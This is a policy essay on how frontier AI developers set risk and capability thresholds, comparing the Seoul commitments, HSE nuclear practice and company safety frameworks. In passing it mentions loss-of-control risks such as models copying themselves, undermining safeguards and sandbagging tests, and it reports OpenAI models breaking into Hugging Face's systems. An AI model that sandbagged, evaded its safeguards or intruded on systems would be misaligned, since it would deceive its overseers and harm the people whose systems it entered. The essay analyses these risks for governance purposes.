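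Before publishing a model's weights, a company should estimate the risk over the whole period in which people might use the model, not only on the day of release. Raman and colleagues point out that a company can quickly withdraw a model it controls but cannot effectively withdraw public weights. If somebody discovers a dangerous use two years later, the copies will still be there, and retraining them may have become cheaper.

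The two forms of release may differ less than the example suggests. In early 2025, the Berkeley paper described virtually all safeguards as unreliable and recommended that some thresholds disregard them. If users can easily get past the interface's filters, its remaining advantages are that the company can see some of the misuse and switch the model off.

### Two companies, each under its own line

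If two companies each adopt a limit of 1 in 5,000 a year for an accident killing 50 people or more, and each correctly estimates its own risk at 1 in 6,000, both may proceed. If the risks are independent, the chance that at least one company causes such an accident is about 1 in 3,000 a year, which is above the limit both chose. Twenty companies had signed the commitments by February 2025, and if each carried this risk, the chance would be about 1 in 300 a year.

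HSE ran into this problem with nuclear reactors. In 1988 it suggested that one considerable accident in 10,000 years, across a programme of modern reactors, would be just tolerable. By 1992 it had concluded that it could not say how many reactors would be too many, because nobody knew how safe future designs would be and competing utilities might propose new stations one at a time. HSE therefore applied its limit to each plant and left the total to a broad judgement that would take account of the benefits of nuclear power. It also acknowledged that it could not include French reactors in its calculations, although an accident at some of them could affect southern Britain.

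Frontier AI has the same difficulty, with more countries involved and no common regulator to make the broad judgement. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) includes the unsolved question of how to measure risk in a way that accounts for how it accumulates across developers.

Adding the risks together can overstate the total. If the same terrorist could use either company's model, the second release may add little to the danger. Each company can use this as an excuse, arguing that its rival has already done the damage. This argument relies on marginal risk, the risk that a model adds to a chosen baseline, and it is weakest when every company uses the others as its baseline. Koessler and colleagues warn that developers might all behave recklessly, partly because each expects the others to.

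A joint limit would remove the excuse, but someone would have to divide it among the companies. A company can set its own limit but has no authority to set its competitors' limits. If twenty companies split a limit of 1 in 5,000 equally, each would have to keep its risk below 1 in 100,000, and each new company would reduce the others' shares.

### Whether benefits can justify the risk

"Intolerable risks are absolute", the Berkeley authors write, and they think no benefit could excuse failing to make reasonable efforts to avoid them. Below that level, they want regulators to give guidance on weighing substantial risks against substantial benefits.

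HSE's position is similar, although it defines tolerability by people's willingness to accept a risk in return for benefits. In its top region, HSE rules out risks "whatever the level of benefits", with narrow exceptions. Emergency crews, for example, may face an intolerable risk for a short time while saving lives. Both positions let benefits justify a risk up to some line, and forbid or nearly forbid this beyond it.

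Whether benefits should influence the limit is a harder question. They seem to have influenced HSE's limits. HSE observed that people accept higher risks for a personal benefit such as pay, and its limit for workers is ten times higher than its limit for the plant's neighbours. Koessler and colleagues say that regulators can set a less strict threshold when the benefits are greater. Maritime regulators have done this systematically by estimating aviation's benefit per death, measured by airline revenue, and applying that ratio to shipping. Koessler and colleagues doubt that revenue would be a suitable measure for AI, because it may not capture benefits such as scientific discoveries.

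Such calculations can make a severe risk look acceptable. Suppose a company expects its next model to save 100,000 lives a year by speeding up drug research. A one per cent annual chance of killing a million people amounts to 10,000 expected deaths a year, so the company can present the model as a net benefit. But the company made the forecast and stands to profit, and nobody has asked the people who might die whether they accept the risk. Ziosi and colleagues add that cost-benefit analysis suits safety-critical decisions poorly when uncertainty is high and many of the harms are hard to quantify.

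Ignoring benefits can also do harm, because people die when a useful medicine arrives late. HSE's research report *Taking account of societal concerns about risk* concludes that attempts to manage risk while ignoring the rewards of taking it are unlikely to succeed. In its 1992 edition, HSE thought that no benefit would persuade society to accept a disaster that was certain to happen, except avoiding an even greater misfortune. An AI developer could try to use this exception by claiming that a less careful rival would otherwise build the dangerous model first, but every developer in a race can make that claim about the others.

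Benefits should therefore count when someone sets the threshold, in public and before there is a finished model to sell. They should not count again when a company finds that its model has crossed the threshold, because by then the company has a strong incentive to overstate them. HSE described the risks of nuclear power and set the limits, but said it was for Parliament and the public to weigh those risks against the benefits. Under the Seoul commitments, a company both sets the limits and weighs the risks against the benefits.

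## Stating the limit as a risk or as a capability

The Seoul commitments let a developer state its limit as either a risk or a capability. A risk threshold sets the greatest likelihood the developer will accept for a given size of harm, such as a 1 in 5,000 chance per year that a model helps somebody kill 50 people. A capability threshold specifies a task, such as guiding a beginner through making a nerve agent, and requires extra safeguards once a model can do it.

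A month after the summit, Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung of the Centre for the Governance of AI compared risk thresholds with capability thresholds in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*. They found risk thresholds more principled and capability thresholds easier to apply, and they advised companies to use both.

The harm a model causes depends not only on its abilities but also on how many people want to misuse it, how skilled and determined they are, and how well society has prepared. For example, a model that writes flawless fraudulent emails does less damage where banks check every unusual transfer. A risk threshold covers all of these factors, but using one requires estimating the risk. A developer can check a capability threshold by testing the model in its own laboratory, though that threshold leaves out most of these factors.

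Some laws use a cruder measure, the amount of computation used to train a model. The EU's AI Act, for example, applies stricter duties above 10<sup>25</sup> operations. Developers can forecast this number before training starts, but it is a poor predictor of harm. Koessler and colleagues would use compute thresholds only as a first filter, to pick out models for closer examination.

### The case for a limit on risk

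The main argument for risk thresholds is that they limit the risk of harm, which is what people care about. A company that uses capability thresholds could test for an alarming capability that turns out to be harmless, or miss an unremarkable one that leads to deaths.

Risk thresholds also express different dangers in the same unit. If a company sets one capability threshold for biology and another for cyberattacks, it may accept a hundred times more expected deaths from one than from the other without noticing. A limit in deaths per year would reveal the mismatch, although Koessler and colleagues concede that estimating the risks would reveal it even without a limit.

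They give two more reasons: a threshold makes a company act on its risk estimates, and it stops the company from deciding afterwards that whatever risk it found was acceptable. Both seem to me to support having any threshold, including one stated as a capability.

Their last argument is that regulators do not know which safeguards will work best in three years. A regulator that sets a risk threshold can let companies find the cheapest way to meet it, but it has to check each company's risk estimates and may have to produce its own.

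### Four objections, and false precision

Koessler and her co-authors regard unreliable estimates as the main objection to stating the limit as a risk. Few incidents have occurred, rare disasters are hard to estimate in any industry, and little is known about why AI models fail. They suggest collecting data on near misses and small harms, which should eventually improve the estimates. Until then, they want companies to give the estimates less weight.

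Another objection is that a general-purpose model is like electricity, because its maker cannot foresee every use or be responsible for all of them. One reply is that courts already handle this problem, since causing a harm does not always make someone liable for it. Regulators could limit a threshold to cases where a single event does great damage and no other company stands between the developer and the harm.

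Companies may also produce low estimates on purpose. One remedy is to ask different experts about each step of a biological attack (planning it, then acquiring, growing, preparing and releasing the material) instead of asking one expert for the overall risk. This makes it harder for any one expert to steer the total, but the company still chooses the experts and multiplies their answers.

Finally, setting a risk threshold means deciding how much a life is worth and how cautious to be when evidence is limited. Koessler and colleagues answer that companies already make these decisions implicitly every time they release a model. I find this their most convincing reply because it also applies to companies that use only capability thresholds.

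A risk estimate can also look more precise than it is. Suppose a company estimates a risk of 1 in 6,000 a year against a limit of 1 in 5,000. It appears to have passed, but if the true figure could lie anywhere between 1 in 600 and 1 in 60,000, the company has learned very little from the comparison. It could publish the range and aim well below the limit. Koessler and colleagues recommend a margin of safety that grows with the size and irreversibility of the harm. With a tenfold margin, the company would have to bring its estimate down to 1 in 50,000, and would then be within the limit even if the estimate were ten times too low.

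### Using the two together

They advise a company to first decide how much risk is acceptable, then build a risk model that maps how an AI model's abilities could lead to harm. The company uses the risk model to work out the level of ability at which the risk would exceed the limit, and what safeguards would bring the risk back down. That level becomes the capability threshold, which the company mainly relies on when deciding whether to train or release a model. American nuclear regulators use risk thresholds in a similar way, to help decide which safety measures to require.

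Koessler and colleagues argue that, for now, the risk threshold should "inform" these decisions, not "determine" them. If an estimate exceeded the limit, the company might have to notify its board or a regulator, or run more tests, but it would not automatically have to stop. It could also keep a capability threshold that the estimates suggested was too loose, if the capability had large benefits or the company had good reason to doubt the estimates.

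This is sensible while the estimates are poor, but it lets a company disregard them. There will nearly always be some reason to doubt an estimate, and the company has the most to gain from finding one when the estimate weighs against a release.

### What the experts thought

Schuett and researchers from the OECD and Oxford put many of these questions to experts in September and October 2024, and published the results in August 2025 as the *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*. They invited 379 people, and 166 from universities, governments, companies and civil society took part. Participants rated 98 statements, and the researchers scored the ratings from −2 for strong disagreement to 2 for strong agreement.

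| Statement, in short | Mean score |
|---|---|
| Companies may play down risks to stay within a risk threshold | 1.44 |
| The lack of reliable risk estimates makes risk thresholds hard to set and evaluate | 1.23 |
| Risk thresholds should inform decisions about deployment | 1.22 |
| Capability thresholds should show when a model needs more mitigations | 1.21 |
| The limits of model tests make capability thresholds hard to set and evaluate | 1.21 |
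| Risk thresholds should help to set capability thresholds | 0.56 |
| Exceeding a risk threshold should trigger a strict rule, such as no deployment | 0.00 |
| AI companies alone should set thresholds | −1.43 |

The experts broadly supported using both kinds of threshold. They were less enthusiastic about deriving one from the other, which is the core of Koessler and colleagues' advice. Private-sector participants were on average neutral about this (−0.08), while the others mildly favoured it (0.70). The experts also agreed about equally strongly that each kind is hard to apply. This casts some doubt on how much easier capability thresholds are, although the experts may still find one kind harder to apply than the other.

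On who should set thresholds, participants preferred panels of governments, companies, academics, civil society and affected people (1.08) to governments alone (−0.42).

The survey has two weaknesses as support for the 2024 paper. Schuett worked on both, and several of the survey's statements follow the paper's distinctions. The survey also never asked directly whether thresholds are a good idea, and its report acknowledges that this may have suggested to participants that they are.

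### The risk that a capability threshold allows

Every capability threshold allows some amount of risk, whether or not the company has worked out how much. OpenAI, for example, tracks a danger if there is a "plausible" route to severe harm, and *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* criticises it for not estimating how probable such routes are. The implied tolerance can be calculated with a simple formula:

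**added risk per year = attempts per year × increase in each attempt's chance of success**

HSE's limit for an industrial accident that kills 50 people or more is 1 in 5,000 a year. The other numbers in this example are illustrative. Suppose somebody attempts an attack on that scale once a decade, or 0.1 times a year. To stay within the limit, a model may raise the chance of success by at most 0.0002 ÷ 0.1 = 0.002, or 0.2 percentage points. If an attacker had a 1 per cent chance without the model, they could have at most a 1.2 per cent chance with it.

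The limit depends on the number of attempts and on the safeguards, because a filter that keeps nine in ten attackers from getting any help cuts the added risk by nine tenths. The table gives the largest permitted increase, in percentage points, in the chance of success of an attacker who does get the model's help.

| Attempts | No safeguards | Safeguards stop 9 in 10 | Safeguards stop 99 in 100 |
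|---|---|---|---|
| One a century | 2 | 20 | No limit |
| One a decade | 0.2 | 2 | 20 |
| One a year | 0.02 | 0.2 | 2 |
| Ten a year | 0.002 | 0.02 | 0.2 |

"No limit" means that even a model that guaranteed success would stay within the tolerance, because so few attackers would ever get its help.

The permitted increase ranges from 0.002 percentage points to no limit, although the tolerance is the same throughout. A company that sets its capability threshold without estimating the number of attempts therefore does not know what risk it is accepting. If it allows an increase of 2 points with no safeguards, it accepts a risk of 1 in 500 a year when there is one attempt a decade, and 1 in 50 a year when there is one attempt a year. With one attempt a decade, the 25-point increase that Raman and colleagues use in their proposal would mean a risk of 1 in 40 a year.

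The formula simplifies reality in at least two ways. One is that it assumes the model has no effect on the number of attempts. If each attempt has a 1 per cent chance of success and a chatbot encourages more people to try, raising the number of attempts from one a decade to two, it adds a risk of 1 in 1,000 a year without making anyone more competent. That is five times the tolerance. The version that Anterola and colleagues published in July 2026 allows for this by multiplying attempts, chance of success and harm per success, with and without AI, and taking the difference.

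The formula also uses the chance that a whole attack succeeds, which no company can test. Companies measure something narrower, such as how many volunteers complete a laboratory task. Suppose a model raises that figure from 10 to 30 per cent, and an attacker who finishes the laboratory work has a 1 per cent chance of completing all the other steps. The chance of a successful attack then rises by 20 × 0.01 = 0.2 percentage points, which is the limit for one attempt a decade. If the other steps become easier and the 1 per cent chance becomes 10 per cent, the same test result implies a rise of 2 percentage points, ten times the limit. Anterola and colleagues think something like this is happening, because design software and laboratory automation are lowering the physical barriers to making biological weapons.

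A company can also mislead itself by measuring the increase as a ratio. Koessler and colleagues point out that a 5 per cent rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5 per cent rise in deaths from shark attacks. Similarly, a model that doubles an attacker's chance of success from 0.1 to 0.2 per cent is within the limit for one attempt a decade, but one that doubles it from 5 to 10 per cent causes an increase 25 times the limit.

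### How good the estimates are

Researchers have made progress on estimating these quantities since 2024. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), by Malcolm Murray, Steve Barrett and colleagues, describes a six-step method. Its steps are to choose scenarios, model each one, estimate the risk without AI, pick indicators such as benchmark scores, estimate how much AI adds to that risk, and combine the results. Experts supply many of the probabilities as ranges, and a computer simulation carries those ranges through to the final figure.

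*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) applies the method to cybercrime. Only one of its nine scenarios, a ransomware attack on a small or medium-sized business, had estimates from a panel of human experts. Because such experts are scarce and expensive, the team also experimented with language models as stand-ins. One of the two main indicators, a set of hacking exercises called Cybench, is no longer useful because the best models were solving about 93 per cent of it by July 2026, according to Anterola and colleagues.

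The risk from cybercrime is relatively easy to estimate because there are records of past attacks. But when Anterola and colleagues estimated how much harm a model as capable as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview would add if the public could use it, they had to supply most of the inputs themselves. Their estimate was about $68 billion a year, on top of an existing $500 billion that could be anywhere from $100 billion to $1 trillion. They assumed that AI would not help defenders, yet nearly three quarters of the added harm came from phishing and other common crimes, where they think defenders' AI tools are most mature.

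They would trigger extra safeguards when a model can complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network at a rate reliably above zero, and they do not base this threshold on the $68 billion. No model released before 2026 had completed the attack. By July 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had completed it in two of ten attempts and Mythos Preview in six. The paper argues for measuring expected harm but proposes a capability threshold, for much the same reasons Koessler and colleagues had given two years earlier.

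Anterola and colleagues declined to propose a number for biological weapons. Sophisticated modern attacks are so rare that nobody can observe how often people attempt them, how often they succeed or how many people they kill. Estimates therefore rely on people's judgment. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 46 experts and 22 generalist forecasters. The median expert put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths at 0.3 per cent, rising to 1.5 per cent if models gained certain abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test.

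That increase of 1.2 points is 60 times the 1 in 5,000 tolerance, for a disaster 2,000 times larger than the one HSE considered. If the estimate were roughly right, models with those abilities would far exceed the limit unless safeguards removed nearly all the added risk.

*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, from the same institute, compares such forecasters' predictions with the results of a randomised trial of laboratory skills. Superforecasters, who are generalists with a strong record of prediction, did better than specialists in biosecurity and virology. After seeing the trial's results and one another's forecasts, the forecasters came much closer to agreeing about the risk of an outbreak. But they could agree and still be wrong, and the trial tested only their predictions about the laboratory, not about epidemics.

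### What the September 2026 workshop paper found

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, which draws on a workshop of 22 experts, gives the fullest account of what risk modeling still lacks. Nobody can check a model of AI catastrophes against past events, as insurers can check a flood model against records of floods, and the model is meant to prevent the events that would test it.

Adding detail to a risk model does not solve the problem. Most risk models treat their inputs as independent, although an AI model that is good at writing malware is probably good at evading detection too. Five inputs have ten pairs that might be related, and ten inputs have 45. Hardly anyone has the evidence needed to estimate these relationships, so a more elaborate model can seem more accurate than it is. The participants saw more promise in combining several weak sources to get at least an order-of-magnitude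 estimate, and in comparing models built on different assumptions. Two models may give different estimates of total damage but the same answer about which safeguard would help most.

The paper also observes that risk models tend to give a lower bound on risk, because they cover only the scenarios somebody thought of. *Dark Speculation* (2025) goes further, arguing that nobody can list all the relevant events for frontier AI. To show that it is under a risk limit, a company needs an upper bound, which has to account for the scenarios its model left out.

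I think the estimates are therefore good enough to enforce a threshold only when they exceed it. If a model's known routes to harm put it 60 times over the limit, adding the unknown ones will not bring it under. The company should then stop or add safeguards unless it can show that the estimate is too high by a similar factor, which is possible because the inputs can err in either direction. An estimate below the limit deserves much less trust, since it might be low only because the list of scenarios is short.

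This is awkward for the Seoul commitments, because paragraph IV lets a company proceed on the strength of just such an estimate.

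## Where developers drew the line

By the end of 2025, no signatory had published a maximum acceptable probability for any severe harm. Twelve companies had published frameworks, and most had set limits on model capabilities but had not worked out how much risk those limits allow. The companies also disagree about which dangers need a limit, and several say they may relax their safeguards if a rival is less careful.

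### Who has published

By METR's count of December 2025, the twelve are Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Eight signatories are not on the list. Six of them, IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu.ai, signed in Seoul and were by then ten months past the deadline they had accepted. The other two, MiniMax and 01.AI, joined in February 2025. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* lists all eight except IBM and Samsung as companies that promised a framework and did not publish one.

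All three Chinese signatories are among the eight. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* describes the promises Chinese companies have made at home instead. Seventeen of them, including Baidu, Alibaba, DeepSeek and ByteDance, signed safety commitments in December 2024 under a state-backed industry alliance, and five more signed an updated version in July 2025. The companies promise to assess models before release, keep testing them afterwards and fix what they find, but the commitments do not specify when a company should stop.

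The closest Chinese counterpart to a Seoul framework comes from two organisations that did not sign the Seoul commitments, the non-profit Shanghai AI Laboratory and the social enterprise Concordia AI. In July 2025 they published a framework for developers to adopt. Its "yellow lines" are early warnings that call for more protection and oversight. Its "red lines" mark unacceptable risk, and crossing one can lead to restrictions on further development or release. A model crosses one of the red lines if it lowers the barriers to acquiring and spreading harmful biological agents.

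METR found capability thresholds, the kind most developers favour, in nine of the twelve published frameworks. The exceptions were those of Cohere, Naver and Nvidia. Fewer than half of the twenty signatories had therefore set such thresholds. Cohere and Nvidia consider likelihood, which the others mostly avoid. Cohere rates the likelihood and severity of harms on a scale from low to very high, and Nvidia scores a risk by multiplying likelihood, severity and "observability". But neither company sets a maximum rating that a model must stay under.

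### Five frameworks compared

The frameworks from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI matter most because these companies build or have built the most capable models. All five documents have changed or are about to change. Anthropic released version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. Google DeepMind (2025) announced version 3 of its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025 and added to it in April 2026. The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) dates from April 2025, and the company said in August 2026 that it was rewriting it. xAI's current text dates from August 2025, and Meta's is the version METR included in its December 2025 comparison.

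In the table, CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

| Company | How bad is "severe"? | Maximum likelihood | Dangers covered | What the company explains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | No measure; the 2025 version aimed to keep risk at "acceptable levels" | None in the 2025 version | CBRN and automated AI research; cyber operations until February 2026 | Why it made the 2026 changes, at length |
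| OpenAI | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage | None | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI self-improvement; persuasion until April 2025 | Its tests for including a danger |
| Google DeepMind | No measure; thresholds mark "heightened risk of severe harm" | None | CBRN, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, automated AI research, misalignment | The routes to harm behind its thresholds |
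| Meta | A list of catastrophic outcomes, such as widespread economic damage from automated fraud | None; Meta hopes for better ways to quantify risk | Cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons | A scenario leading to each outcome |
| xAI | More than 100 deaths or $1 billion of damage from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism; nothing for loss of control | None | Malicious use, including CBRN and cyber weapons; loss of control | Five steps by which AI could help make a biological or chemical weapon |

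The third column is the same in every row. OpenAI and xAI have at least put numbers on the size of the harm, but the numbers are far apart. A cyberattack that killed 500 people would count as severe for xAI and probably not for OpenAI, and OpenAI's threshold for damage is hundreds of times higher. Which company is stricter also depends on the probability of harm each accepts. If xAI privately accepted a one in ten chance of its smaller disaster and OpenAI accepted a one in 10,000 chance of its larger one, OpenAI would be much more cautious. Neither company has stated the probability it accepts, so outsiders cannot tell which is stricter.

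Developers often defined their thresholds in qualitative terms where they could have used likelihoods. Anthropic's 2025 policy required stricter safeguards once a model could "significantly help" people with a basic technical background to make and use CBRN weapons. OpenAI's comparable High threshold is "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices making known biological or chemical threats. Suppose 12 per cent of novices completed a laboratory procedure without a model and 18 per cent completed it with one. One tester could call that meaningful because success rose by half, while another could disagree because more than four in five still failed, and neither company's wording settles which is right.

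A developer can draw an exact line, as OpenAI did for AI self-improvement. The threshold is a model that produces a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and keeps doing so for several months. If a generation took a year in 2024, the threshold would be roughly ten weeks. This doesn't measure how dangerous that pace would be, but two observers with the same records should agree on whether a model had crossed the line.

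#### Which dangers count

The ministers in Seoul named two dangers: chemical and biological weapons, and loss of control. All five companies in the table cover the weapons, but coverage of loss of control is much less consistent. Meta and G42 do not cover it. xAI covers it but defines no unacceptable outcome for it. Google DeepMind has thresholds for misalignment, where a model pursues aims its developers did not intend, but describes them as exploratory and sets no criteria for accepting the risk.

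OpenAI tracks AI self-improvement as a full category, with thresholds that require safeguards. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* places several risks more closely related to loss of control in a lower tier of research topics, including a model copying itself, undermining its safeguards and deliberately underperforming on tests ("sandbagging"). These risks do not yet have thresholds because OpenAI is still developing ways to think about and measure them.

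Cohere says it leaves out self-replicating models and radiological and nuclear weapons because research on how likely such harms are is immature and often lacks clear theories of how they would happen. The ministers had noticed much the same gap in the evidence on loss of control and called for more data. Cohere's argument is a good reason to distrust a precise threshold but a weak reason to have none, because a company that excludes every danger it cannot yet measure will exclude the newest ones.

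Companies also drop dangers they once covered. OpenAI's original framework would have rated a model Critical for persuasion if its content could make almost anyone act on a belief against their own interests. OpenAI removed the category in April 2025, saying that persuasion does not meet its definition of a severe harm. It now handles persuasion through rules for the model's behaviour, limits on political campaigning and investigations of misuse. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz found the argument unconvincing in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*. He accepted that society must deal with many aspects of persuasion, but did not think this excused OpenAI from dealing with its share.

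OpenAI returned to the subject thirteen months later, in May 2026, when it published a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to show how it meets new legal requirements in California and the EU (OpenAI, 2026). It covers harmful manipulation and loss of control as well as CBRN weapons and cyberattacks. Lawmakers influenced this list of dangers, which is longer than the one OpenAI chose for its Preparedness Framework. The company still calls the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach.

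Anthropic removed its cyber category in February 2026. By September, OpenAI had found that its newest model reached the highest cyber threshold in OpenAI's framework. A model of the same ability at Anthropic would have had no cyber threshold to cross under the February policy.

#### What the companies explain

Under Paragraph II of the Seoul text, companies should explain how they decided on their thresholds. Their published explanations mostly cover which abilities matter. Google DeepMind, for example, identifies the main foreseeable ways a model could cause severe harm, and sets each of its "Critical Capability Levels" at the smallest set of abilities a model would need to cause that harm. This is a sensible way to choose which abilities to watch, but it doesn't specify how probable the harm must be before the company considers the risk intolerable.

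The twelve published frameworks contain almost nothing on that question. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* found no company that documented how it had set a risk tolerance, and nearly all of them scored zero for seeking outside or public views. Britain's HSE had at least published its reasoning about nuclear risk and invited comments on it. In standard risk management, as Ziosi and colleagues describe it, an organisation chooses its criteria for acceptable risk during planning, before any analysis. Most AI companies have instead chosen their tests and safeguards first and never gone back to choose the criteria.

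### Who still promises to halt

The Seoul promise covers both developing and deploying a model. METR found conditions for halting deployment in nine of the twelve frameworks and conditions for halting development in eight, but only six had both: those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft. Amazon, Naver and xAI had conditions only for deployment, Magic and Nvidia only for development, and Cohere had neither.

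Version 3 of Anthropic's policy has since removed the company's commitments to pause regardless of what its competitors do. Anthropic explained the decision in detail, which the SaferAI researchers who graded the frameworks consider better than changing a policy without comment. But paragraph IV of the Seoul commitments makes no exception for what rivals do, so Anthropic's framework now commits it to less than the text it signed.

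The promises that remain are of very uneven strength:

| Company | What it promises if safeguards fall short | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | To "halt further development" at its Critical thresholds | Says nothing about withdrawing a model already released |
| Meta | To stop development if a model reaches the critical threshold and Meta cannot mitigate the risk | Counts only a model that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe |
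| xAI | That it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" | Applies only to risks that are "material and unjustifiable", and even then xAI "may" act |
| Google DeepMind | Conditions for halting both deployment and development | Graded weaker than the promises of OpenAI, Meta and xAI |
| Anthropic | Until 2026, to pause training of more capable models | Removed the unilateral commitment in version 3 |

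OpenAI and Anthropic have both left the judgment of whether a risk is tolerable to people who run the company that wants to release the model. OpenAI's leadership is responsible for final decisions, "including accepting residual risks", although a board committee can review them and the board can reverse them. Under Anthropic's 2025 policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer made the final determination.

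In practice, reaching a threshold has usually led developers to add safeguards rather than halt. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) records that several companies released models in 2025 with extra protections because testing could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. This follows the frameworks, which reserve a halt for cases where the protections are not good enough. The promise to halt had no public test at the highest level until the summer of 2026.

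#### OpenAI's Critical threshold

OpenAI's framework has two levels. A High model could amplify existing routes to severe harm and needs adequate safeguards before release. A Critical model could open unprecedented routes to severe harm and needs safeguards even during development. For cyberattacks, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* treats a model as Critical if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets given only a general goal.

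On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out this level for a forthcoming model called Astra. It tightened security and paused internal activities involving Astra that did not yet meet the new requirements. Eleven days later, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI had paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, and many Astra workloads remained paused. OpenAI said it took these measures because of the evidence about Astra and a recent incident in which other OpenAI models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

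OpenAI released GPT‑6 Astra on 3 September, 27 days after the "cannot rule out" statement. Its *Safety overview* (2026) confirmed that the model was the company's first to reach the Critical level in cybersecurity, and said that OpenAI had significantly strengthened its protections against harmful use.

The episode is the best evidence so far that a threshold can change what a company does. OpenAI disclosed the result within a day, slowed its research and accepted the added burden, which included monitoring that used about 20 per cent as much computing power as the work it monitored. A company without a written threshold might well have done less.

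But the pause was narrower than the phrase "halt further development" suggests. Work on Astra could continue wherever it met the new controls, which OpenAI was defining in the same weeks. The 2025 critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* had already argued that the company had not yet worked out its response to Critical capabilities or committed itself to any level of assurance for its safeguards. OpenAI then set the standard itself, judged that Astra met it and released the model. That judgement may have been correct, but outsiders had no standard written in advance to check it against.

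OpenAI then began rewriting the framework because its models were approaching or reaching thresholds that mostly dated from 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI says it wants to extend its safeguards to cover training as well as deployment, which would make the framework stricter in that respect.

xAI's revision in 2025 went the other way. A draft of its framework contained specific capability thresholds. In July 2025 the company released Grok 4, whose results on cyber tests exceeded them, and in August it published a final version without those thresholds. The draft had never been binding, and xAI may have had good reasons to think its numbers were wrong, but it gave no clear justification for the change.

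### The December 2025 grades

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a paper from the AI risk management non-profit SaferAI, assesses the twelve frameworks against 65 weighted criteria drawn from practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four groups of equal weight: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and governing the company. Frameworks were scored from 0 to 100 per cent on each criterion, and firm promises scored higher than phrases such as "may consider". Two researchers did the initial scoring and two others reviewed every score for consistency.

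The overall scores run from 34 per cent for Anthropic to 8 per cent for Cohere, with a median of 18. A company that matched the best practice among its rivals on every criterion would have scored 54.

| Company | Overall | Setting a risk tolerance | Promise to halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (2025 policy) | 34% | Below 10% | 50% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 16% | 50% |
| Meta | 21% | 22% | 50% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | Below 10% | 25% or less |
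| xAI | 16% | 13% | 50% |

The study's closest measure of how developers decided what is intolerable is its score for setting a risk tolerance. The highest score among the twelve developers was Meta's 22 per cent. The score combines several questions. Meta earned 75 per cent for describing in words the outcomes it wants to prevent, but 10 per cent for combining severity with probability, which it received for expressing hope that the science of quantifying risk would improve. OpenAI and Magic also received 10 per cent on that question, for putting rough numbers on the harm but not its probability. Almost no developer earned anything for explaining how it had arrived at a tolerance.

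No company came close to setting a measurable standard for safeguards either. The researchers were looking for something like a promise that fewer than one in 100 attempts to get round a model's refusals would succeed. None of the twelve scored above 10 per cent on this criterion, so the companies' frameworks define "adequately mitigated" no more clearly than the Seoul commitments did.

Google DeepMind, for example, scored 10 per cent for describing a tolerance because it ties its thresholds to a "heightened risk of severe harm" and defines neither "heightened" nor "severe". The researchers also marked it down for changes between versions 2 and 3 of its framework. In version 2, one threshold for automated AI research referred to a rate of progress substantially faster than in 2020 to 2024, with a doubling as the example. Version 3 refers to "historical rates" instead and omits the doubling.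 It also replaces two cyber thresholds that had numerical benchmarks with one that has none.

Google DeepMind describes the same revision quite differently. It says that it "sharpened" its definitions to pick out the threats that most need strict management, and that it now explicitly determines whether a risk is acceptable. Both descriptions can be true. A company can concentrate on fewer and graver dangers while describing them less exactly, and it can formally decide that a risk is acceptable without publishing the test it applied. The missing test matters more to an outsider who wants to check the decision. In April 2026 the company also introduced Tracked Capability Levels in some domains, which partly answers the researchers' criticism that it had only one level for most dangers.

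The study has limits, most of which it acknowledges. It graded published documents, so a careful company that writes little scores poorly. SaferAI had helped G42 write its framework, which came third with 24 per cent. Other assessments, which also count factors such as published safety research, put Google DeepMind well ahead of Meta.

A more serious weakness is that companies earn marks for having a process, not for choosing a sensible limit. Highbar, the imaginary signatory that would accept anything up to an even chance of killing a billion people, states both a size of harm and a probability, so it would probably have outscored all twelve real companies on combining the two. Low marks for setting a tolerance therefore show that the companies have not disclosed how much risk they accept, not that they accept more than a company with high marks would.

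To explain the pattern of scores, the researchers add together the best practices in each area. On governance, these would earn 75 per cent, and companies could simply adopt them, since banks and power stations have had risk committees and internal auditors for decades. On analysing risk, they would earn only 39 per cent, which may mean that the methods do not exist yet. A lack of methods excuses a company for having a rough estimate, but hardly for not saying how much risk it would accept. That is a choice, and HSE made it for nuclear power while its own estimates were still uncertain.

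### Judging a model against its rivals

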